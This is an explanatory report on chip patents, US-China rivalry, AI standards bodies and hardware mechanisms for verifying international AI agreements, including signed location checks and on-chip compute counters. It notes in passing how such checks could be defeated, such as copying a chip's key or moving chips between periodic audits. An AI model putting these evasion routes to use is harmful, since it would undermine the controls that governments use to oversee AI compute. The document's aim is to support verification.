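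ASML's patents are a small part of its power, however. Chinese engineers can read them and legally use any inventions in them that aren't patented in China. They still have to make the mirrors and light source accurately enough, get thousands of parts to work together, and keep the machine running all day in a factory. ASML and its suppliers learned how to do this over decades and keep much of it secret, so customers would still have nowhere else to buy the machines if all of ASML's patents expired tomorrow.

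A patent licence alone would not give China most of the technology it lacks. A licence from a memory maker would let a Chinese company make HBM without being sued over that maker's patents, but would not give it the skill to bond 16 layers with few defects. Export controls are more effective because they can block machines, software and technical help as well as permission to use an invention.

Chinese patents still matter where Chinese companies have technology that foreign companies want. In February 2025 South Korean media reported that Samsung had agreed to license YMTC's patents on hybrid bonding, which joins silicon wafers by connecting their copper contacts directly. Samsung wanted the method for its next generation of NAND flash, and memory makers also expect to use it in future HBM. If the reports are right, Samsung, one of the world's largest memory makers, chose to pay a Chinese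 competitor rather than try to avoid its patents.

China's growing portfolio will probably bring its companies more deals like this, and it should also protect them when they start selling AI hardware abroad. If CXMT exported HBM, for example, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could all sue, and CXMT would have a much better chance of getting a cross-licence if it owned patents they needed. Such patents give real bargaining power, but mainly to the companies, which would normally use it to get lower royalties.

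Beijing could use Chinese companies' patents against other governments only if the patents covered a method that foreign chipmakers could not avoid, in the countries where those chipmakers have their factories. Beijing would also have to be willing to stop the Chinese companies from licensing the patents, which its rules on technology exports might allow. Hybrid bonding is the most plausible such method so far. But although YMTC holds hybrid bonding patents that Samsung reportedly needs, it still requires an American export licence to buy the tools for its own factories.

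## What does this rivalry do to cooperation on AI safety?

There is no public case of a patent or trade-secret dispute blocking an AI safety standard or an international agreement on AI, and researchers have hardly studied the question. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking that countries comply with an AI agreement. It assesses only their technical feasibility and leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, which would include patents. No treaty with such checks exists yet, so patent owners have had no reason to sue over one.

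The rivalry could still weaken cooperation on AI safety. Distrust in the bodies that write AI standards is documented, although intellectual property did not cause most of it. Rivalry also plausibly makes companies more secretive and therefore harder to inspect. Patents might block the hardware needed to verify an agreement, but this is speculative. There is also good evidence that depending on the same standards and suppliers keeps rivals working together.

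### Distrust in the standards bodies

Much of the international work on AI safety and management standards happens in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a committee run jointly by the standards organisations ISO and IEC. Countries join through their national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, universities and government agencies. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute as the committee's secretariat and Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. Diab worked for Huawei when the committee first met in 2018. The US government would be unlikely to welcome a Huawei employee as chair of a committee with an American secretariat today.

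SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, for example by assessing risks and keeping records, and outside auditors can certify that a company follows it. It does not limit what a model can do or how much computing power anyone may use to train one.

The United States and China both still take part in SC 42. More than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies were due to attend its April 2026 meeting in Singapore, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. Singapore used the meeting to put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI with benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

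China is heavily involved in this work. It has nearly 400 registered experts in ISO and IEC work on AI, according to China National Radio's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026). It also has 155 registrations across all the working groups of SC 42, though an expert who sits in two groups may count twice. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 29 of the 78 are foundational and the other 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities. One Chinese proposal, drafted with several other countries, is a guideline on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and model "poisoning".

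The country that leads a standards project runs the drafting, but other countries can still amend or reject the result. According to *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), a Chinese standards official said that EU bodies had adopted a China-led standard on data quality as a technical reference for checking AI compliance. The official had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, European regulators judged the standard by its content rather than its origin.

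The American government is much more suspicious. A State Department official said in June 2026 that the United States opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms". According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the White House does not want transnational organisations to write standards that Russia and China can shape. This objection applies most strongly to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, where governments themselves are members.

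The United States also works on AI testing in a smaller group, an international network on measuring advanced AI made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. China is not a member. NIST, the American standards agency, says its AI centre takes part partly to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". In February 2026 NIST launched a project on standards for AI agents. *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, presents the project as part of the competition with China.

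#### Was intellectual property ever the obstacle?

The best-documented delay in AI safety standards is in Europe, and published explanations for it mention neither China nor patents. The EU's AI Act relies on "harmonised standards", and a company that follows them is presumed to meet the law's requirements. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The standards were due in August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported that by that spring the two bodies expected to finish in 2026.

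In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The standards take legal effect only after the Commission has checked them against the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

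Adam Leon Smith's newsletter on AI standards attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and legal requirements that no existing standard covered. Separately, campaigners have complained to the European Ombudsman about the committee's transparency and whether its experts come from a wide enough range of backgrounds.

Patents matter little to AI risk-management standards. ISO, IEC and the ITU share a patent policy under which the owner of an essential patent can license it free of charge, license it on reasonable terms, or refuse. If the owner refuses, the committee has to write the standard without the patented method. That can be difficult for a radio standard, but practices such as keeping a risk register don't depend on patented inventions.

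Copyright has caused more trouble. ISO and IEC fund part of their work by selling standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public should have free access to certain harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, and ISO and IEC have since gone to court to defend their copyright. The dispute could make ISO and IEC less willing to let Europe build on their texts, but it is about how to fund standards and is unrelated to rivalry over chips.

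### How to check what a chip is doing

Management standards would not be enough for an agreement to limit AI development, because each side would want proof that the other was not secretly training a forbidden model. Hardware verification mechanisms could provide some of that proof. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the task of locating AI chips from the task of verifying that known chips are not being used for a large training run.

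To check a chip's location, a server in a known place can send it a signal, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the signal, the round trip was at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. The method fails if someone copies the key out of the chip, because a different machine could then answer.

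*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that this method, backed by physical inspections, would be the most practical way to locate chips. It would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. The study also warns that such systems have serious weaknesses that have received too little attention.

An inspector could check how a chip is being used if circuits inside it counted its calculations and signed the total. The inspector would then compare that total with what the data centre had declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that software-based location checks could be ready soon. On-chip counters, proofs of how a company trained a model, and hardware off-switches still need research, although these are the mechanisms a treaty would need most.

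#### The Chip Security Act

Congress is interested in location checks mainly as a way to enforce export controls on China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

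The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical measures such as periodic audits. Rehman objects that periodic visits would give smugglers time to move chips before the auditors arrived, and adds that nuclear inspectors avoid this by coming at short notice.

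In June 2026 Huizenga (2026), a Republican congressman, proposed adding a version of the act to the annual defence bill. This version would start with a Commerce Department study of possible mechanisms. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) predicted that the Senate's defence bill would include the act too. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill in November.

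The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia had already built location software that customers could choose to install, Reuters reported in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025).

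American proposals to require tracking features in chips have probably made it harder to use the same hardware to verify a treaty. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a tracking mandate would make foreign customers suspect American government control of the technology. Beijing would have good reason to reject a verification system that Washington had designed to keep chips out of China, even if the engineering was sound. It would be more likely to accept a system that engineers from both countries had designed and could examine.

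### Could patents block the checks?

Courts have already ruled on patents for checking a device's location, but in cases about gambling and phones. GeoComply, which checks that online gamblers are where they say they are, sued a competitor, Xpoint, over such a patent. Crouch (2024) reports in *Federal Circuit Summarily Affirms Invalidity of Geolocation Patent Under Section 101* that a judge held ten of the patent's claims ineligible for patent protection. On appeal, the Federal Circuit upheld that ruling without a written explanation in *Geocomply Solutions Inc. v. Xpoint Services LLC* (2024).

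Such patents could be invalid because American law does not protect abstract ideas, even if a computer carries them out. In May 2025 the same appeals court upheld the invalidation of four location patents that the company Geoscope had asserted against Apple and Google. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Keep Win as Appeals Court Axes Geolocation Patents* (2025), the court found that claims in one of them covered only "collecting, comparing, and reporting data using conventional components". A patent on comparing a chip's reported location with its export licence could fail for the same reason.

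GeoComply now sees a market in AI chips. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* supports the Chip Security Act as a remedy for smuggling. GeoComply would have an interest in the act even without a valid patent, because a law that requires location checks creates customers for companies that sell them.

Patents on hardware, such as a circuit that detects tampering or counts calculations reliably, would be stronger. But some of the basic methods can no longer be patented because they were published long ago. In 1993, the computer scientists Stefan Brands and David Chaum described how to work out the maximum distance to a device by timing its replies.

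The parties to an agreement could also switch to another verification mechanism if one became too expensive. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and only four include on-chip verification mechanisms. As a last resort, inspectors could make sure that a data centre stayed switched off. A patent owner could therefore make verification more expensive or less convenient, but would struggle to prevent it.

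The danger would grow if a law or treaty named one method, because the patent owner could then charge for access to the whole market. CSET recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, so that the industry can test several. That would also let companies avoid an expensive patent.

#### What ten modest royalties add up to

Suppose a treaty requires a verification mechanism in one million new accelerators costing $30,000 each. Ten companies each own a patent needed to build the mechanism, and each asks for 0.5% of the accelerator's price.

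| Royalty | Per chip | For one million chips |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, 0.5% of the chip's price | $150 | $150 million |
| Ten owners, 0.5% each of the chip's price | $1,500 | $1.5 billion |
| Ten owners, 0.5% each of a $20 security part | $1 | $1 million |

Economists call this problem royalty stacking. Each owner asks for a small share and has no reason to consider what the other nine are asking. The last row differs only in the price used to calculate royalties. American courts generally try to limit damages to the value the patented feature adds, so ten owners of patents on a small security circuit would probably get much less than $1.5 billion.

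The patent owners could also collect royalties only once on each chip, because a sale exhausts the patent rights in it. A data centre that bought licensed chips would owe nothing more for running the checks built into them.

Even the full $1.5 billion would add only 5% to the price of the chips, and governments that wanted an agreement badly enough could pay it themselves. A patent owner that refused to license at any price would be a bigger problem, particularly if a rival government had told it to refuse. No government is known to have given such an order.

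### Secrecy and inspection

Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement would need to see some of what chip companies and AI developers most want to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that developers often treat the architecture of their models as highly sensitive intellectual property. Companies may also fear that verification hardware would create new weaknesses that others could use to steal their data, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).

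Companies would guard these secrets even without rivalry between states, but the rivalry plausibly makes them more cautious, because a foreign inspector could pass what they learn to a competitor or a government. After the thefts from Micron, Google and TSMC, TSMC seems very unlikely to let a Chinese official examine its production line. China's punishment of TechInsights suggests that Beijing also objects to outsiders who publish what they find inside Chinese hardware.

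An inspector's honest report might also break Taiwan's law on core chip secrets or China's rules on sending data abroad, so a treaty would need to include exemptions.

Secrecy also makes it harder to find chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to a company, but found the buildings for only 15% of the total. It was looking for large sites and used public sources, so a government with inspectors and informants could do better. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

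Cryptography could in theory let a company prove that it followed the rules without revealing its model, but such proofs are currently impractical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* roughly estimates that they would take 500,000 times as much computing, and adds that existing versions do not hide the model's architecture. Inspectors could instead measure a data centre's power use and network traffic from outside the chips, which would take less computing. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work in a sealed facility that both sides trust.

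Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar conflict. In the early 1980s, countries that enriched uranium with centrifuges wanted to show they were not making bomb material, but did not want to reveal how the machines worked. They agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice, a limited number of times a year, under rules about what the inspectors could see. The countries in those talks were on friendly terms, which the United States and China are not, but they were commercial competitors with valuable secrets.

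### Why rivals still work together

Standards bodies remain one of the places where American and Chinese experts regularly meet. In November 2025 China hosted JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, in Chengdu. More than 100 delegates attended, including Americans, Russians and Europeans, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. JTC 1 listed 25 full members for its next meeting, in São Paulo in May 2026, again including China, Russia and the United States. Companies take part because they want to sell the same product in many countries and lose influence if they stay away. The US government accepted this argument when it exempted most standards work from its export rules.

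American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). China has been the Americans' most frequent foreign partner since 2017, when it overtook Britain. However, most American research on AI safety has no foreign co-authors. The paper describes verification methods as suitable for joint work because both sides would have to trust them.

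Dependence on the same suppliers could make an agreement easier to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only a handful of companies supply advanced packaging, HBM and the best lithography machines, so inspectors could count new accelerators at a few factories instead of searching for them around the world. Current export controls could make a later agreement harder to verify, because China is building its own supply chain to escape them. Inspectors will then have more factories to watch, and more of them will be in a country that distrusts the rest of the system.

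#### Licences as an inducement

Governments could also offer licences to countries that join an agreement. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent. Richer members set up a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes, and it could cover the cost of patents and royalties. Even with the fund, Indian companies complained that the owners of one substitute asked far too much for it.

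An AI agreement could give its members free use of verification patents, and perhaps cheaper licences for memory or networking technology. This idea is speculative, because no government has offered such a deal. Private companies own most of the patents and would expect payment. China also needs foreign machines and chips much more than it needs patent licences, so relaxed export controls would be a more attractive offer, but Congress is moving towards tighter ones.

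### Ways around a patent

Companies could solve much of the problem in advance by pledging to license their verification patents for free. Chipmakers have a reason to make this pledge if the law will require all of them to include a verification mechanism anyway. A good pledge would cover every maker of AI chips, including Chinese ones, and would bind anyone who later bought the patents. A patent licensing firm that never signed the pledge could still enforce its own patents. Researchers can help by publishing their designs early, which stops others from patenting them.

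Patent pools prevent royalty stacking by charging one price for all the owners' patents. The best-known American example dates from 1917, when the country needed military aircraft quickly. The Wright-Martin and Curtiss companies owned the most important patents, and Wright-Martin had demanded 5% of the price of every aircraft. In March, Congress set aside $1 million to buy or seize the basic patents. By July the manufacturers had formed a pool that charged them $200 per aircraft, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin and $40 to Curtiss.

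People often cite the aircraft pool as proof that a government can break a patent deadlock. The researchers Ron Katznelson and John Howells argue instead that patents were not holding the industry back, and that the government, as almost the only buyer of aircraft, used the pool to get a lower price. On either account, the pool depended on a single government with enough power to make the patent owners accept it. No government has that power over American, Taiwanese, South Korean and Chinese companies at once.

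Companies from rival countries can still pool patents voluntarily. Huawei, for example, has licensed Wi-Fi patents through a pool with Philips, Panasonic and SK Telecom. But owners who expect to earn more by licensing alone can stay out, and a pool of competitors needs careful rules to avoid breaking competition law.

#### Government use and compulsory licences

A government can also override a patent and pay compensation. In the United States, patent owners cannot block work done for the federal government, and this rule may extend to checks that the law requires private companies to carry out. In 2014 the Federal Circuit ruled against IRIS, a patent owner that had sued Japan Airlines over its inspection of electronic passports. The court held that the airline was acting for the government because federal law required the inspections, so IRIS could seek money only from the government. A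 data centre that ran location checks under a federal mandate could make the same argument, although a court might treat a private data centre differently from a border check. The American ruling would not protect a factory in Taiwan.

Other countries can issue compulsory licences, which let someone use a patent without the owner's permission. Article 31 of the WTO's TRIPS treaty sets the conditions. The applicant must normally try to get a licence on reasonable terms first, although a government can waive this requirement in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The owner must receive adequate payment.

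Two of the conditions restrict compulsory licences for AI chips. For semiconductor technology, Article 31 allows such licences only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive behaviour. A treaty organisation that built its own measuring devices would probably qualify, but a company that put a patented circuit into chips and sold them for profit might not. The licence must also be mainly for the domestic market, so a Taiwanese licence would not cover most of the accelerators made there, because they are exported. The domestic-market limit does not apply if the licence corrects anti-competitive behaviour, but a court or agency would first have to find that the patent owner had behaved anti-competitively.

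Article 73 of TRIPS lets governments depart from the treaty to protect their essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2020 a WTO panel applied it in a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which had cut off relations with Qatar. The panel accepted that the exception covered Saudi measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes.

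Countries that have just signed a treaty to cooperate would find it hard to use the security exception in Article 73, because they would have to claim an emergency in their relations with each other. Article 73 also covers action under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security, so countries could probably set patents aside if the Security Council ordered them to install verification hardware. However, the United States and China can each veto such an order.

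A government could also invoke the exception to cancel a rival's patents. That would give the rival an excuse to do the same, and companies might then keep more inventions secret. Neither Article 31 nor Article 73 would give anyone access to trade secrets.

### Can standards carry an agreement?

Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) made an early case for building AI agreements on standards. Cihon argued that ISO, IEC and similar bodies already know how to reach agreement among experts and spread the results. Their cybersecurity standards had reached nearly 160 countries. Standards are voluntary, but governments can write them into law and large customers can require them in contracts. WTO members must also generally base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. Cihon hoped that drafting AI standards would build trust between rival countries and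 laboratories.

Some of this has happened. SC 42 has produced a management standard that auditors can use, and American and Chinese experts still attend its meetings. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that countries outside the rivalry, such as Canada, Japan, Australia and EU members, could counterbalance tension between the United States and China. Singapore's proposal on testing is an example. Formal standards are slow to write, as the European delays show. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relays an argument that government AI safety institutes could write standards faster than SC 42, though other countries might see them as less legitimate. Standards from the institutes' current network would have that problem in China, which is not a member.

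The opposing view is that rivalry over chips will block any serious agreement before standards can help. Limits on the most powerful AI systems would have to cover the chips that train them. Washington wants to keep those chips from China, and Beijing wants to stop depending on chips that Washington controls. Neither has much reason to let the other inspect its data centres while that contest continues. The engineers on standards committees cannot decide how much computing power each country may have.

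The evidence since 2019 supports Cihon on the less contentious subjects, such as terminology, risk management and perhaps testing. The sceptics have the better argument about limits on training, because the main obstacle is that neither government has agreed to any. If the two governments ever agreed to cap the size of training runs, they would need a common way to count calculations and a common format for the signed reports. Their engineers could settle both in advance without revealing a chip design, which could shorten the delay before a cap took effect.
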